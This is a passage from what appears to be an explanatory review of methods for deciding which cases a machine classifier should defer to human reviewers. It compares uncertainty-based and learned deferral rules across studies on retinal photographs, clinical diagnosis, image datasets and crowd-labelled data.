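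Raghu and colleagues also ranked photographs by how far the doctors' grades were from the verdict, and worked out how many doctors' grades would produce a ranking as good as each method's. The direct method matched about five doctors and the indirect one about four, but their rank correlations were closer than those counts suggest. The best direct model reached 0.682. The best indirect one reached 0.660, about halfway between the correlations for four doctors (0.641) and five (0.676).

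A clinic whose classifier has learned from several doctors' grades can get most of the forecast of where doctors will disagree without training another model. This is a problem for a rule that sends doctors the photographs the classifier is most uncertain about, because doctors are also more likely to get those photographs wrong. It does not show whether subtracting a disagreement forecast improves the choice of cases.

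### What doctors know that the model doesn't

A predictor can forecast only the average human error among patients with identical input data. Doctors may have information about those patients that neither the classifier nor the predictor receives.

In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) examined doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors can base this decision on the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which combines nine facts about the patient, such as blood pressure and pulse. The researchers counted a patient as needing admission if they went on to need urgent treatment, died within 30 days or had to return to hospital. The doctors made the right decision 55% of the time and admitted 99% of the patients who needed it. Admitting only patients who scored above 2 would have been right 66% of the time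 and would have caught 97% of those who needed admission.

The researchers then paired patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapped the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors knew nothing useful beyond those facts, the swaps should remove errors as often as they add them. Among 1,000 pairs, 42 swaps added errors and only 2 removed them. The doctors were less accurate than the score, but they knew something it left out, perhaps whether a patient was taking blood thinners. Because most swaps made no difference, the test is strong evidence that the doctors had extra knowledge, but not that they had much of it.

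*Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) proposes a way to use human expertise without forecasting human error on each case. The method sorts cases into groups within which no available model can separate positives from negatives, then checks whether doctors' answers can. Suppose that half of the X-rays in a group show a collapsed lung and every model gives each X-ray a probability of 0.5, so the average squared error is 0.25. If doctors are right on 80% of the X-rays that show a collapsed lung and 80% of those that don't, a system could predict 0.8 when the doctor says yes and 0.2 when the doctor says no, which lowers the error to 0.16.

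Their Theorem 4.1 guarantees an improvement of at least four times the squared covariance between the doctors' answers and the truth, minus a small allowance for any differences the models can still detect. The covariance here is 0.15, so the guaranteed improvement is the full 0.09.

On a real X-ray task, the doctors were less accurate than the algorithms overall but could improve the algorithms' predictions for nearly 30% of patients, whom the researchers could identify in advance. Doctors also added substantial information on cases where several models agreed.

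### A different pile of cases

Even a good record of doctors' errors comes from an ordinary mix of cases, but under the uncertainty rule, they review only group B. In the 1,000-case pile, doctors are wrong on 8.4% of all cases and 28% of group B. A clinic therefore needs a separate error rate for each kind of case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* that people did badly on cases an AI system had deferred. They asked 198 people whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. Volunteers had previously been right on 96.1% of such photographs. On 80 photographs that the AI had deferred, participants who received no message about the AI's decision were right only 58.4% of the time. The difference can't be attributed to triage alone, because the participants were not the earlier volunteers and the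 researchers had picked the photographs so that the AI was wrong on half of them.

When participants couldn't see the AI's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs that it had labelled correctly, out of the 80 in the study. On the photographs that it had got wrong, they were right 50.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested whether recorded human accuracy predicts accuracy under triage. Their 2,000 participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Without AI help, they were right on 68.9% of all statements, but on only about 64% of those where OpenAI's GPT-4o was uncertain. In another part of the experiment, the AI decided the other statements and people judged only the uncertain ones, without seeing its assessments. Their accuracy was consistent with the same 64%, so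 recorded accuracy on uncertain statements was a good predictor, and the overall average would have been too high.

A change in the share of positive cases may be harder to account for. About 65% of the statements were true, and the researchers told participants this. They considered a rule under which the AI would accept every statement with a probability above 0.58 and leave the rest to people. True statements would be less common among the rest, so people who still expected 65% would accept too many false ones. The existing record implied that people would be 61.2% accurate on these statements. The researchers' model predicted that accuracy would be 65.3% if people learned the new share and adjusted. They didn't test this rule, so both figures are forecasts.

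The opposite could happen in a clinic. If the machine handles the clearly healthy eyes, disease becomes more common among the photographs that doctors review. Doctors who notice this may call more borderline cases diseased, which would reduce misses but increase false alarms.

Difficult or uncertain cases also take longer to review. Bondi and colleagues assumed 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult photograph and 1 second for an easy one. In the first stage of Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, participants could see the AI's assessment and spent about 40% less time on a statement it rated as certainly true than on one it rated as 50% likely to be true. If a clinic sets its review budget from the average time per case, its doctors will therefore have to rush or leave the list unfinished.

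Agarwal and colleagues saw little sign that accuracy fell as people worked through 30 or 40 statements. But the typical first-stage participant finished in 44 minutes, so this result is a poor guide to a full day of difficult cases. The mammography research described earlier found a large decline over a single morning.

### Telling reviewers that the machine deferred

Telling reviewers about the machine's decision can also change how accurate they are on the same case. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, telling participants that the AI had deferred raised their accuracy from 58.4% to 61.9%. The researchers suggest that people took the message as a sign of difficulty and concentrated harder. On photographs where the AI's prediction was wrong, showing the prediction without saying that the AI had deferred lowered accuracy to 41.9%, compared with 50.6% in the other conditions.

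Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, found a harmful effect of the deferral message itself. They asked 259 clinicians to treat simulated patients, based on real cases, who had severe breathing problems. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease, and an AI system made a separate prediction for each condition. Clinicians first treated three patients without AI. For the next six, one group could see every prediction, while for the other group the researchers hid all the wrong predictions, and a few right ones, behind the message "the model defers to you". The table covers only the conditions with predictions selected for hiding:

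| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the AI deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Untreated when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treated when treatment wasn't needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatment but not the extra missed treatment. The overall fall from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% was statistically significant. A forecast based on how these clinicians worked without AI would have underestimated their rate of missed treatment by 11 percentage points.

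Unlike in the Serengeti experiment, clinicians could still see the AI's predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may explain the result. They may have focused on those predictions, or taken the missing one to mean that the condition was absent, although they had all ticked a box confirming that a deferral didn't mean this. Tiredness may also have contributed, because the patients without AI always came first, and the researchers discovered a fault in the survey's selection of cases after they had collected the data.

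The two experiments suggest that a clinic should collect its data on human error using the same screen and messages that doctors will see in practice, and count misses and false alarms separately. They don't settle whether the clinic should announce deferrals.

### Differences between reviewers

A forecast of human error usually describes an average reviewer. In group B of the 1,000-case pile, the machine is wrong 30% of the time and doctors 28%, so having doctors review 100 cases prevents two errors. That 28% could be the average of one doctor who is wrong 10% of the time and another who is wrong 46%. Sending the 100 cases to the first doctor would prevent 20 errors, while the second would add 16. The average is accurate if the clinic assigns cases at random, but it leaves out most of the benefit the clinic could get by choosing which doctor reviews them.

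Pooling also makes disagreement harder to interpret. Suppose one doctor refers every borderline photograph and another refers none. They disagree on all of these photographs, even though each is consistent. Raghu and colleagues' method doesn't account for which doctor gave each grade, so it can't distinguish disagreement caused by a difficult photograph from disagreement caused by the doctors' different habits.

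In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians' reactions to the AI varied with their experience of similar tools. Among the 181 who hadn't used such tools before, the deferral message was associated with a 13-percentage-point rise in missed treatment, compared with 2 points among the 78 who had. The study was too small to test this difference reliably, and the experienced group was also older and included more physicians. If the pattern is real, a forecast made when a clinic first introduces a system could become too pessimistic as staff get used to it.

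The value of a review can vary just as much. When Shah and colleagues made a false alarm count five times as much as a miss, consulting the radiologist had estimated value for the decision in only 7 of the 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. An average over all 25 would hide the 18 with no estimated value.

Estimating each doctor's error rate separately takes much more data than pooling the doctors. If a doctor is wrong on 20 of 100 marked answers, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Reaching that precision for each of ten doctors on each of ten kinds of case would take 10,000 marked answers, compared with 1,000 for pooled estimates.

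The extra data may not be worth collecting. Agarwal and colleagues divided participants into stronger and weaker groups in several ways, such as by accuracy on earlier statements. They calculated how much accuracy would improve if each group had its own rule for which statements to automate and what AI information to show. The predicted gain was at most about half a percentage point. However, they didn't consider matching particular statements to particular people, which is where the two doctors in the group B example would make the most difference.

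## What did the direct comparison on eye photographs find?

Error forecasts are worth having only if using them selects better cases for human review than using the classifier's own uncertainty does. Raghu and colleagues compared the two approaches on eye photographs in 2019. The difference rule beat the uncertainty rule on their main test set, but we can't tell from the study's design how much of that advantage came from forecasting human error.

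The study also used an older image classifier, Inception-v3, a standard network of the mid-2010s, although better ones already existed for the same task. Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, replaced an Inception-v3 classifier with ten copies of a newer version and used sharper images and more training data. The chance that the system scored a random eye with referable disease above a random eye without it rose from 0.942 to 0.986.

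### Three scores for the same photographs

The classifier learned to predict the distribution of doctors' grades for each photograph. If three doctors gave a photograph grades of 2, 3 and 3, the target was one third for grade 2 and two thirds for grade 3. To improve calibration, the researchers retrained the last stage of the network on photographs with at least two grades.

They then ranked the test photographs by three triage scores:

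| Triage score | What it uses | Usable in a clinic? |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty, m(1−m) | The classifier's probability of referable disease | Yes |
| Predicted difference | Two small networks' forecasts of machine and human error | Yes |
| True difference | The doctors' grades and agreed verdict for each test photograph | No |

For each score, the researchers automated a share of the photographs, divided the doctors' grades equally among the rest and took a majority vote. They tried budgets of one, two and three grades per photograph in the full set. They drew the grades at random from those doctors had already given. No doctor worked under any of these rules, so the results leave out any effect of triage on how doctors work.

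### Machine error from repeated ranking

Calculating the true difference requires a value for the machine's error on each test photograph, which comes from the 2,000 draws described earlier. The machine's cut-off changed between draws because the number of referrals depended on which doctors' grades were drawn.

Suppose that there are 1,000 photographs. Every doctor refers 150 of them, no doctor refers another 750, and half of the doctors refer each of the remaining 100. The number of referrals averages 200 and falls between 190 and 210 in about 96% of draws. The machine errors then depend on where the classifier ranks each photograph:

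| Rank by score | Labelled referable | Machine error if referable | Machine error if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150th | 100% of draws | 0% | 100% |
| 195th | 86% | 14% | 86% |
| 205th | 18% | 82% | 18% |
| 300th | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Only photographs close to the cut-off get a machine error between 0% and 100%. For nearly all the others, the number shows only whether the machine's label was right. The true difference is therefore close to an answer key, because it reflects whether the machine got that particular photograph wrong and how many of the doctors did.

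### Fewer mistakes than doctors or machine alone

Doctors working alone were wrong on about 5.5% of photographs and the classifier on about 4%. "Optimal triage" lowered the error to about 3.5%. Raghu and colleagues don't say which score produced the 3.5% figure, and they report the other comparisons between scores only as curves. Ranking by m(1−m) beat both full automation and giving every photograph an equal share of grades. The predicted difference did better than m(1−m), and the true difference did much better than the predicted one.

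Combining the classifier with doctors beat both baselines at all three budgets. It still did when the researchers required only 30% or 40% of the grades, instead of a majority, to favour referral, and when they added the classifier's label to the doctors' grades on reviewed photographs.

The gain over full automation is five photographs in every 1,000. The researchers don't give the size of their test set, but they cite Krause and colleagues as its source. If they used the 1,813 gradable test photographs described there, the gain is about nine photographs, and a different sample of patients could easily change the result.

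Doctors had a lower error than the machine on about 5% of photographs. This figure mostly reflects the machine's error rate, though Raghu and colleagues present it as evidence that people and machines are good at different cases. Under repeated ranking, doctors have the lower error on almost any photograph that the machine labels wrongly and at least one doctor labels correctly. The machine was wrong on about 4%, so a figure near 5% is unsurprising. The predicted difference is better evidence that the differences are predictable, because it improved the results without using the verdicts on the test photographs.

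Because the gap between the predicted and true differences was large, the researchers suggested that better triage predictors could help more than slightly better diagnosis. They may be right, but the gap overstates the possible gain. In the 1,000-case pile, knowing in advance who would be wrong on each case would cut the errors from 76 to about 20, and the true difference has a similar advantage over any real forecast.

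### Photographs the machine got entirely right

Some clinics may consider a machine's mistake much worse than a doctor's and want to automate only photographs on which the machine is almost never wrong. To see how many there were, the researchers ranked the photographs by each score, from most to least suitable for automation, and went down each list until the machine made a mistake. The machine made no mistakes on the first 35% of the test set when ranked by m(1−m), and none on the first 44% when ranked by the predicted difference. Both figures held in each of three training runs, but the machine could still have a small error rate on similar photographs outside the test set.

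On a second set of photographs, unlike the first, m(1−m) gave a slightly larger error-free group than the predicted difference did. Each photograph had many grades but no agreed verdict, so the study used half of its grades as the reference label and the other half as the doctors' answers. These labels were noisier, and the machine's error rate was about 10%. Doctors did better than the machine on about 10% of photographs, again close to its error rate. Combining machine and doctors still beat either alone.

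One training run caused the reversal. In that run, two photographs that the machine had labelled wrongly appeared about a tenth of the way down the list ranked by predicted difference, which cut the rule's error-free share from 24% to 10%. Raghu and colleagues point out that the rules perform about equally well if one allows for those two mistakes. However, a clinic with a single trained predictor could not know whether it had the unlucky one. The size of an error-free group depends entirely on where the first mistake falls, so the 9-point lead on the main test set is also weak evidence. Combined error is a steadier measure because two misplaced photographs barely change it.

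### What the error networks learned

One small network learned to predict when the classifier would disagree with the doctors, and the other learned to predict when doctors would disagree with each other. Neither network learned from agreed verdicts.

This sounds worse than it is. Let M and H be the machine error and human error on a photograph, and suppose that all mistakes are independent. With two possible labels, the chances of disagreement are

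machine and one doctor: M(1−H) + H(1−M),

two doctors: 2H(1−H).

Subtracting the second from the first gives

(M − H)(1 − 2H).

Doctors' mistakes inflate both forecasts, but subtracting one from the other removes most of the excess. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time and doctors 5%, the machine disagrees with a doctor 14% of the time, and two doctors disagree with each other 9.5% of the time. The difference is 4.5 percentage points, close to the true 5-point difference in error rates.

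A machine-error rule that used only the first forecast wouldn't have this protection. In the study, the overall error rate was 4% for the machine and 5.5% for the doctors. At those rates, the machine and a single doctor would disagree on about 9% of photographs, and the doctor would be wrong in more than half of those cases.

The subtraction fails when most doctors are wrong. If the machine is wrong 5% of the time and doctors 80%, the machine disagrees with a doctor 77% of the time, and two doctors disagree with each other 32% of the time. The score is strongly positive, so the rule sends doctors a photograph that it should leave to the machine. Krause and colleagues' test set included such photographs. The majority vote of three retina specialists missed 11.9% of the eyes with referable disease, and the same specialists recognised the disease in those eyes only after discussing their disagreements.

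Other features of the study weaken the cancellation. The classifier learned from doctors' grades, so it probably shares some of their mistakes. When a photograph had several grades, the researchers compared the classifier with the doctors' combined verdict, which is usually more accurate than one doctor's. The machine-error network also learned from the classifier's training photographs, on which the classifier probably made fewer mistakes.

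The doctors who graded the training and test photographs also differed. In the training photographs for their related work on disagreement, Raghu and colleagues found that doctors disagreed about referral on more than 20% of images. Mostly specialists graded the test photographs, and they agreed more often. A network trained on the first group's grades would tend to overestimate the specialists' errors and leave too many photographs to the machine. The predicted difference worked despite these problems, so it might have worked better with better training labels.

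### How much came from extra opinions?

The budget allows an average of one doctor's grade per photograph. If the machine handles two thirds of the photographs, doctors can grade each of the rest three times. Part of the improvement over doctors alone, and over the machine alone, therefore comes from combining opinions.

Combining several doctors' grades can help without any triage. In Krause and colleagues' study, single ophthalmologists were wrong about referral on an average of 4.5% of photographs, while the majority vote of three was wrong on 3.6%, about a fifth fewer. The specialists' grades improved more when combined, but those specialists had also set the reference labels.

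The study has no control in which the automated photographs were picked at random and the grades reallocated in the same way, but a rough calculation can estimate the result. If three opinions also cut the error of the doctors in the 2019 study by a fifth, from 5.5% to 4.4%, and the machine handled a random two thirds of the photographs at 4% error, the combined error would be about 4.1%. With this budget, extra opinions alone would not beat full automation, so choosing the photographs must have contributed to the fall to 3.5%. With two or three times as many grades, extra opinions could account for more of the improvement.

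The researchers referred a patient only if more than half of the grades favoured referral, so a tie meant no referral. Adding a second grade to the first could therefore correct a false alarm but never a missed case, so the curves depend partly on whether reviewed photographs had an odd or even number of grades.

None of this explains why the predicted difference beat m(1−m). Both rules had the same number of grades and allocated them the same way, except that each rule assigned any spare grades to the photographs its score ranked hardest.

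### The missing machine-error rule

The difference rule uses trained forecasts of both machine and human error, but Raghu and colleagues didn't test the machine-error forecast alone. That forecast could have produced all of the improvement, and the human-error forecast could have added nothing or even made the results worse.

Later researchers have described the method in different ways. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) presents it as a comparison between the classifier's confidence and the expert's expected accuracy. It objects that the classifier is trained separately, so the training may aim for accuracy on cases that the expert could handle instead. Okati and colleagues tested a rule under Raghu's name, but their version ranks cases only by the classifier's highest probability, so their results for it are results for an uncertainty rule.

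*RetinaGuard* (Sulman, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) provides part of the missing comparison. It used RETFound, a network first trained on 1.6 million retinal images, to look for 24 diseases in eye photographs. A decision counted as unsafe if it was wrong about whether the eye was normal or missed any disease that was present. A separate predictor was trained to recognise unsafe decisions from image quality, several measures of the classifier's uncertainty and, when the extra computation seemed worthwhile, disagreement with a second classifier. Unlike the machine-error network in the 2019 study, this predictor was trained on photographs outside the classifier's training set.

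They tested the predictor on 640 photographs with two versions of RETFound. With 128 reviews, the results were:

| | Weaker version | Stronger version |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe decisions in the test set | 280 | 229 |
| Expected catch from random choice | 56 | 46 |
| Caught by lowest confidence | 88 | 68 |
| Caught by the predictor | 119 | 82 |

The predictor's lead was statistically significant with the weaker version of the network. With the stronger version, it caught only 14 more unsafe decisions than selecting the lowest-confidence cases did, and the difference was not statistically significant. A trained machine-error forecast could therefore explain much of the improvement in the 2019 study, and the improvement might be smaller with a better classifier. However, two versions of one network are weak evidence of a trend. The predictor's ranking quality also fell from 0.766 to 0.558 on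 photographs from a different population and other cameras.

Sulman and colleagues counted every unsafe decision sent for review as caught. Their results therefore compare a rule based on predicted machine error with one based on model uncertainty, but don't show whether predicting doctors' mistakes would help.

Training a rule to choose which cases humans review can also make the choice worse. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) studied the detection of glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. They used 101,442 eye photographs, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared five uncertainty scores with two methods that learn when to defer to a human, and measured accuracy on the photographs left to the machine, giving eyes with and without glaucoma equal weight.

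With three of the uncertainty scores, including the classifier's plain probability, accuracy rose as the machine deferred more photographs. Both learned methods also raised accuracy at first, but it began to fall at about 15% deferral with one and about 40% with the other. One of them had learned to defer mostly photographs of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the machine was likely to get them wrong. Small changes in the penalty for deferring also caused large changes in how many photographs these methods deferred, which would make a fixed review budget hard to meet.

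One of the uncertainty scores also failed. It switches off random parts of the network and measures how much the output varies, and using it made accuracy fall steadily as deferral increased. Neither learned method used a record of doctors' mistakes, so their poor results aren't direct evidence against a difference rule. But they show that a trained rule can learn a pattern in the labels, such as which eyes have the disease, instead of the pattern in the machine's errors.

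## When does comparing machine with human beat confidence alone?

Some rules, unlike the trained rules in the glaucoma study, learn from the answers of both the machine and the decision-maker that takes the deferred cases. These rules clearly beat confidence when that decision-maker is good at some kinds of case and poor at others. When it is good at nearly everything, confidence does about as well and needs no labelled cases.

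### Fitting a rule to a finished classifier

The simplest way to learn a difference rule leaves the classifier as it is. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* does this with a *backup model*, which takes the deferred cases in place of a person. The researchers ran both models on labelled cases and trained a small network, g, to predict one of three targets:

| Target | Value on a labelled case | Defer when |
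|---|---|---|
| Diff-01 | 1 if only the backup is right, −1 if only the classifier is right, otherwise 0 | g > c |
| Diff-Prob | Backup's probability for the correct label minus the classifier's | g > c |
| MaxProb | Backup's highest probability for any label | g minus the classifier's confidence > c |

The review budget sets the threshold c.

Suppose the classifier labels a healthy eye diseased with a confidence of 0.95, and the backup gives "healthy" a probability of 0.9. Diff-01 is 1 and Diff-Prob is 0.9 − 0.05 = 0.85, so both train the network to defer such cases. MaxProb is 0.9, which is lower than the classifier's confidence, so with c at 0 the rule would keep the wrong answer even if g predicted the backup's confidence perfectly. MaxProb can account for a backup that is better at some cases than others, but it doesn't correct the classifier's overconfidence.

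Diff-01 is the easiest target to use with people because it needs only a doctor's label and a reference label. Its average over similar cases is machine error minus human error, which is the ideal triage score. The other two targets need probabilities from the reviewer. If several doctors have graded each case, a clinic could use the share who chose each label as these probabilities.

### A specialist, noisy labels and rare categories

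The paper tests these targets in three situations where its theory predicts that confidence will do badly. No people took part.

In the specialist test, the classifier had learned all 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The backup was a larger model trained on every picture from the 119 dog categories but on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures. A confidence rule sends the backup any picture the classifier is uncertain about, including many that the backup is more likely to get wrong. The learned rules deferred mainly pictures of dogs and were more accurate than the confidence rule, especially when they deferred few pictures.

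For the noisy-label test, the researchers gave random labels to the training pictures in 10 or 25 of CIFAR-100's 100 categories of everyday objects. Both models trained on these labels, so neither could do better than guess in those categories. The classifier was least confident there, so the uncertainty rule wasted much of its review budget on those pictures, as it does on group B in the 1,000-case pile. The learned rules left the pictures with extremely low confidence to the classifier and used the budget on other pictures.

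In the rare-category test, some CIFAR-100 categories had only 50 training pictures each, while the rest had 500. The test set contained equal numbers of each, so the classifier's probabilities, learned from the uneven mix, were unreliable. The backup was a larger network that was more accurate on the rare categories. Diff-01 learned to send pictures from those categories to the backup, and this was the test where it most clearly outperformed confidence alone.

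Confidence did about as well as the learned rules when the backup had trained on all the categories. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, repeated the ImageNet test and give figures for this case. The classifier alone was right on 67.6% of pictures and the backup on 70.8%. Deferring a quarter of the pictures gave these results:

| Pictures deferred | Combined accuracy |
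|---|---|
| Random quarter | 68.4% |
| Least confident quarter | 70.0% |
| Quarter chosen by Diff-01 | 70.2% |
| Quarter chosen by MaxProb | 70.4% |

Choosing by confidence gained 1.6 percentage points over random choice, and the best of these learned rules added less than half a point more. A strong general-purpose classifier makes most of its mistakes on images that are ambiguous for any model. Its probabilities already measure that ambiguity, so a forecast based on them adds little.

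A learned rule can also *overfit*, which means it learns patterns in its training cases that don't hold for new ones. When the dog specialist had trained on 8% of the other pictures, it was harder to predict where the specialist would do better than the classifier. Diff-01 then did well on its training cases and badly on new ones. Its network was small by modern standards, with hidden layers of 64 and 16 units, but its 1,000 input probabilities gave it about 65,000 adjustable numbers.

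### Learning a ratio instead of a difference

Soen and colleagues looked for a rule that would be less likely to fail. Their method gives each labelled case two weights, one for the classifier's answer and one for the backup's:

weight = e^(−loss/γ),

where γ controls how sharply the weight falls as the loss rises. If a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a right answer has a loss of 0 and γ is 0.5, then right answers have a weight of 1 and wrong answers about 0.14. A network learns to distinguish the cases as weighted for the classifier from the same cases as weighted for the backup. Its output can be converted into a ratio for each kind of case:

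(average weight for the classifier) ÷ (average weight for the backup).

Statisticians call this a density ratio. The rule defers the cases with the lowest ratios first. With doctors as the backup, the ratios in the 1,000-case pile would be 0.68 for group C, 0.82 for D, 0.98 for B and 1.02 for A, which matches the order of the ideal ranking.

A ratio can give a different order when both decision-makers are often wrong. Suppose the machine is right on 20% of cases in a new group and doctors are right on 40%. The group's ratio is 0.64, so the rule would rank it ahead of group C for review, although 100 reviews would prevent only 20 errors in the new group, compared with 35 in group C.

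The researchers compared the methods on CIFAR-100 and on two sets of small medical images. In the specialist tests, the backup had trained on only a fifth of the images outside its speciality. The table shows accuracy when the classifier passed on half of the images:

| | Everyday objects, generalist backup | Tissue, specialist backup | Skin, specialist backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 60.6% | 85.0% | 76.0% |
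| Backup alone | 67.9% | 83.2% | 72.4% |
| Random half | 64.3% | 84.1% | 74.2% |
| Diff-01 | 67.9% | 84.6% | 76.4% |
| MaxProb | 68.2% | 87.1% | 75.5% |
| Density ratio | 68.2% | 87.0% | 76.1% |

Confidence also reached 68.2% on the everyday objects, so a learned rule gained nothing there. The density ratio beat confidence in both specialist tests, and confidence did very badly on the skin images. Diff-01 was the best rule for skin but did worse than the classifier alone for tissue. A clinic that chose Diff-01 because it succeeded on one task could lose accuracy on another, so the clinic would need to test the rule on labelled cases it hadn't used for training.

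The new results for rare categories agreed with the earlier ones. When the classifier passed 10% of the pictures to humans, accuracy was 41.8% with Diff-01, 40.7% with confidence and 40.2% with random choice. Noisy labels harmed selection by confidence less than before. When half of the pictures went to humans, accuracy was 61.3% with confidence and 61.2% with Diff-01. This test was a milder version of the problem because only ten categories had noise.

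### Training the classifier and the rule together

A classifier that learns together with its triage rule can concentrate on the cases it will keep. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* does this by adding "defer" to the list of labels. The training penalty on a case is

−ln q(correct label) − r ln q(defer),

where q is the network's probability for each option and r is 1 if the expert labelled the case correctly and 0 if not. When the expert is wrong, the penalty rewards only the correct label. When the expert is right, it rewards both the correct label and deferral, which compete because the probabilities must add up to 1.

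Let E be the probability that the expert is right on a given kind of case. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the probabilities settle at

q(label) = (true probability of that label) ÷ (1 + E),

q(defer) = E ÷ (1 + E).

The network therefore defers when the expert is more likely to be right than the network's best label, which is the ideal rule when reviews cost nothing. In group C, the machine is right 60% of the time and doctors 95%, so the values are 0.31 for the machine's label and 0.49 for deferral.

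In one of the paper's experiments, the task was to sort pictures into the ten categories of CIFAR-10, and a simulated expert was perfect on five categories and guessed on the other five. With a small training set of 2,000 pictures, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy and the comparison method reached 62.33%.

The comparison method, which the paper calls "Confidence", follows Raghu and colleagues in training one network to label the pictures and another to predict whether the expert will be right. The classifier or the expert decides each case, whichever has the higher predicted probability of being right. Because this method also predicts human error, the result shows that joint training can beat separate training when data are scarce, but not that either beats the classifier's confidence alone. The researchers attribute the gap partly to having to train two networks on so little data.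 With the full training set of 50,000 pictures, joint training led by an average of only one percentage point across a range of simulated experts.

They also used real human labels from CIFAR10H, in which about 50 crowd workers labelled each of 10,000 pictures. Half of the pictures taught the rule where people make mistakes, and the other half tested it:

| Method | Pictures sent to people | Combined accuracy |
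|---|---|---|
| Separate networks | 21% | 95.09% |
| Joint training | 48% | 96.29% |
| People alone | 100% | 95.22% |

Joint training did better than people working alone, with fewer than half as many reviews. Its lead over separate networks is harder to interpret, because it sent people more than twice as many pictures as separate networks did. A fair comparison would have both methods send people the same number of pictures.

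### Alternating between the model and the rule

Okati and colleagues sort each batch of training cases by the model's loss minus the human loss. They set aside the cases with the largest differences, up to the share that people have time to review, and train the model on the rest. They repeat these steps because updating the model changes which cases people should review. After the last round, they train a separate network to imitate the sorting on new cases.

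In the earlier 72-point example, the points came from two curves of different steepness, but the model could fit only one curve. With the alternating method, the model fit some parts of the data very closely and people handled the rest, so the loss fell by more than half compared with ordinary training and ideal triage.

They then tested the method on 24,783 tweets that people had sorted into hate speech, offensive language or neither, and on 10,000 images of galaxies that people had sorted into two shapes. They compared it with four alternatives, whose names can mislead:

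| Name | How it works |
|---|---|
| Score-based triage | Trains an ordinary classifier and reviews the cases with the lowest confidence |
| Confidence-based triage | Reviews cases in the same order, but assumes that people are equally accurate on every case, trains the classifier accordingly and stops when it is more confident than people are accurate |
| Surrogate-based triage | Trains a classifier with an extra "defer" label |
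| Full automation triage | Trains an ordinary classifier, then a network that imitates its ideal triage rule |

The alternating method had the lowest error on both tasks at every review budget tested. It did best when people could review up to 80% of the tweets and 60% of the galaxies, which is far more than many institutions could have people review. It beat both methods that ignore how human error varies between cases, but its classifier was also trained differently from theirs, so part of the improvement may have come from the classifier rather than the choice of cases.

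The reference labels were also biased in people's favour. Each tweet had labels from three to five people and each galaxy from at least 30. The researchers treated the most common label as the truth and drew the reviewer's answer from the same set, so human error was just the share of people who disagreed with the majority. If two of three people called a harmless tweet offensive, the third person's correct answer counted as the mistake. With only two galaxy shapes, human error could never exceed 50%, even on images that nearly everyone misread.

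### When more reviewers weaken the classifier

A clinic with several doctors can add a "defer" label for each one, as Mao and colleagues do. But *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) explains that this can harm the classifier. In the standard version, the training penalty has one term for the correct label and another for each doctor who was right. A case that ten doctors get right therefore has 11 times the weight of a case they all get wrong. This concentrates training on cases that people find easy, where the clinic least needs a good classifier.

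Adding doctors also brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the machine is right 75% of the time on some kind of case, and each doctor is right 95% of the time. With one doctor, the ideal values of q would be 0.38 for the machine's label and 0.49 for deferring to the doctor. With ten doctors, they would be 0.071 for the label and 0.090 for deferring to each doctor. The order is still correct, but a smaller training error could reverse it.

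One proposed remedy rewards only the highest-scoring doctor among those who were right. Montreuil and colleagues show that training then pushes down the scores of the other doctors who were right. A doctor who scores slightly higher early in training can keep scoring highest, and the network may never learn that a colleague is better at a rare disease.

Their own method gives the network separate outputs for the label probabilities and for each doctor's chance of being right, and compares them only when deciding who takes the case. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, it did better than the standard version in all 36 matched comparisons. The classifier also stayed accurate on CIFAR-10H, the set with crowd workers' labels. These results support predicting machine and human accuracy separately, as Raghu and colleagues did. But the competing methods also learned from the experts' answers,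 so the tests don't show how much any of the methods improves on using confidence alone.

### Uneven skill that the rule can predict

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* tested more directly when human error matters. It used chest X-rays and simulated radiologists, whose accuracy could depend on whether the X-ray showed a support device such as a tube. It compared an uncertainty rule, a difference rule with separate networks, and joint training, all with the same review budget.

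When the radiologist was right 70% of the time on both kinds of X-ray, the uncertainty rule and the separate networks did equally well. When the radiologist's accuracy differed between the two kinds, the separate networks did better than the uncertainty rule, and joint training did better still. The separate networks improved on the uncertainty rule by about half as much as joint training did, so forecasting the radiologist's errors and training the parts together each accounted for about half of the total improvement.

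Real reviewers' strengths may be harder to predict than strengths simulated with a rule about tubes. If nothing in the input shows where a doctor will do well, the best forecast for every case is the doctor's average error. The cases then stay in the same order as under confidence alone, so collecting the doctor's labels would not have helped the clinic choose which cases to review.

A difference rule can raise accuracy even when the reviewer is less accurate than the machine overall, provided the reviewer's strengths are predictable. In Bailo's Doom experiments, sending a specially trained model's least confident answers to a weaker reasoning model never made the combination more accurate than the trained model alone. The skin specialist was also less accurate than the classifier, by 3.6 percentage points, but sending the specialist the images selected by Diff-01 raised accuracy by 0.4 points.

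### Enough paired labels

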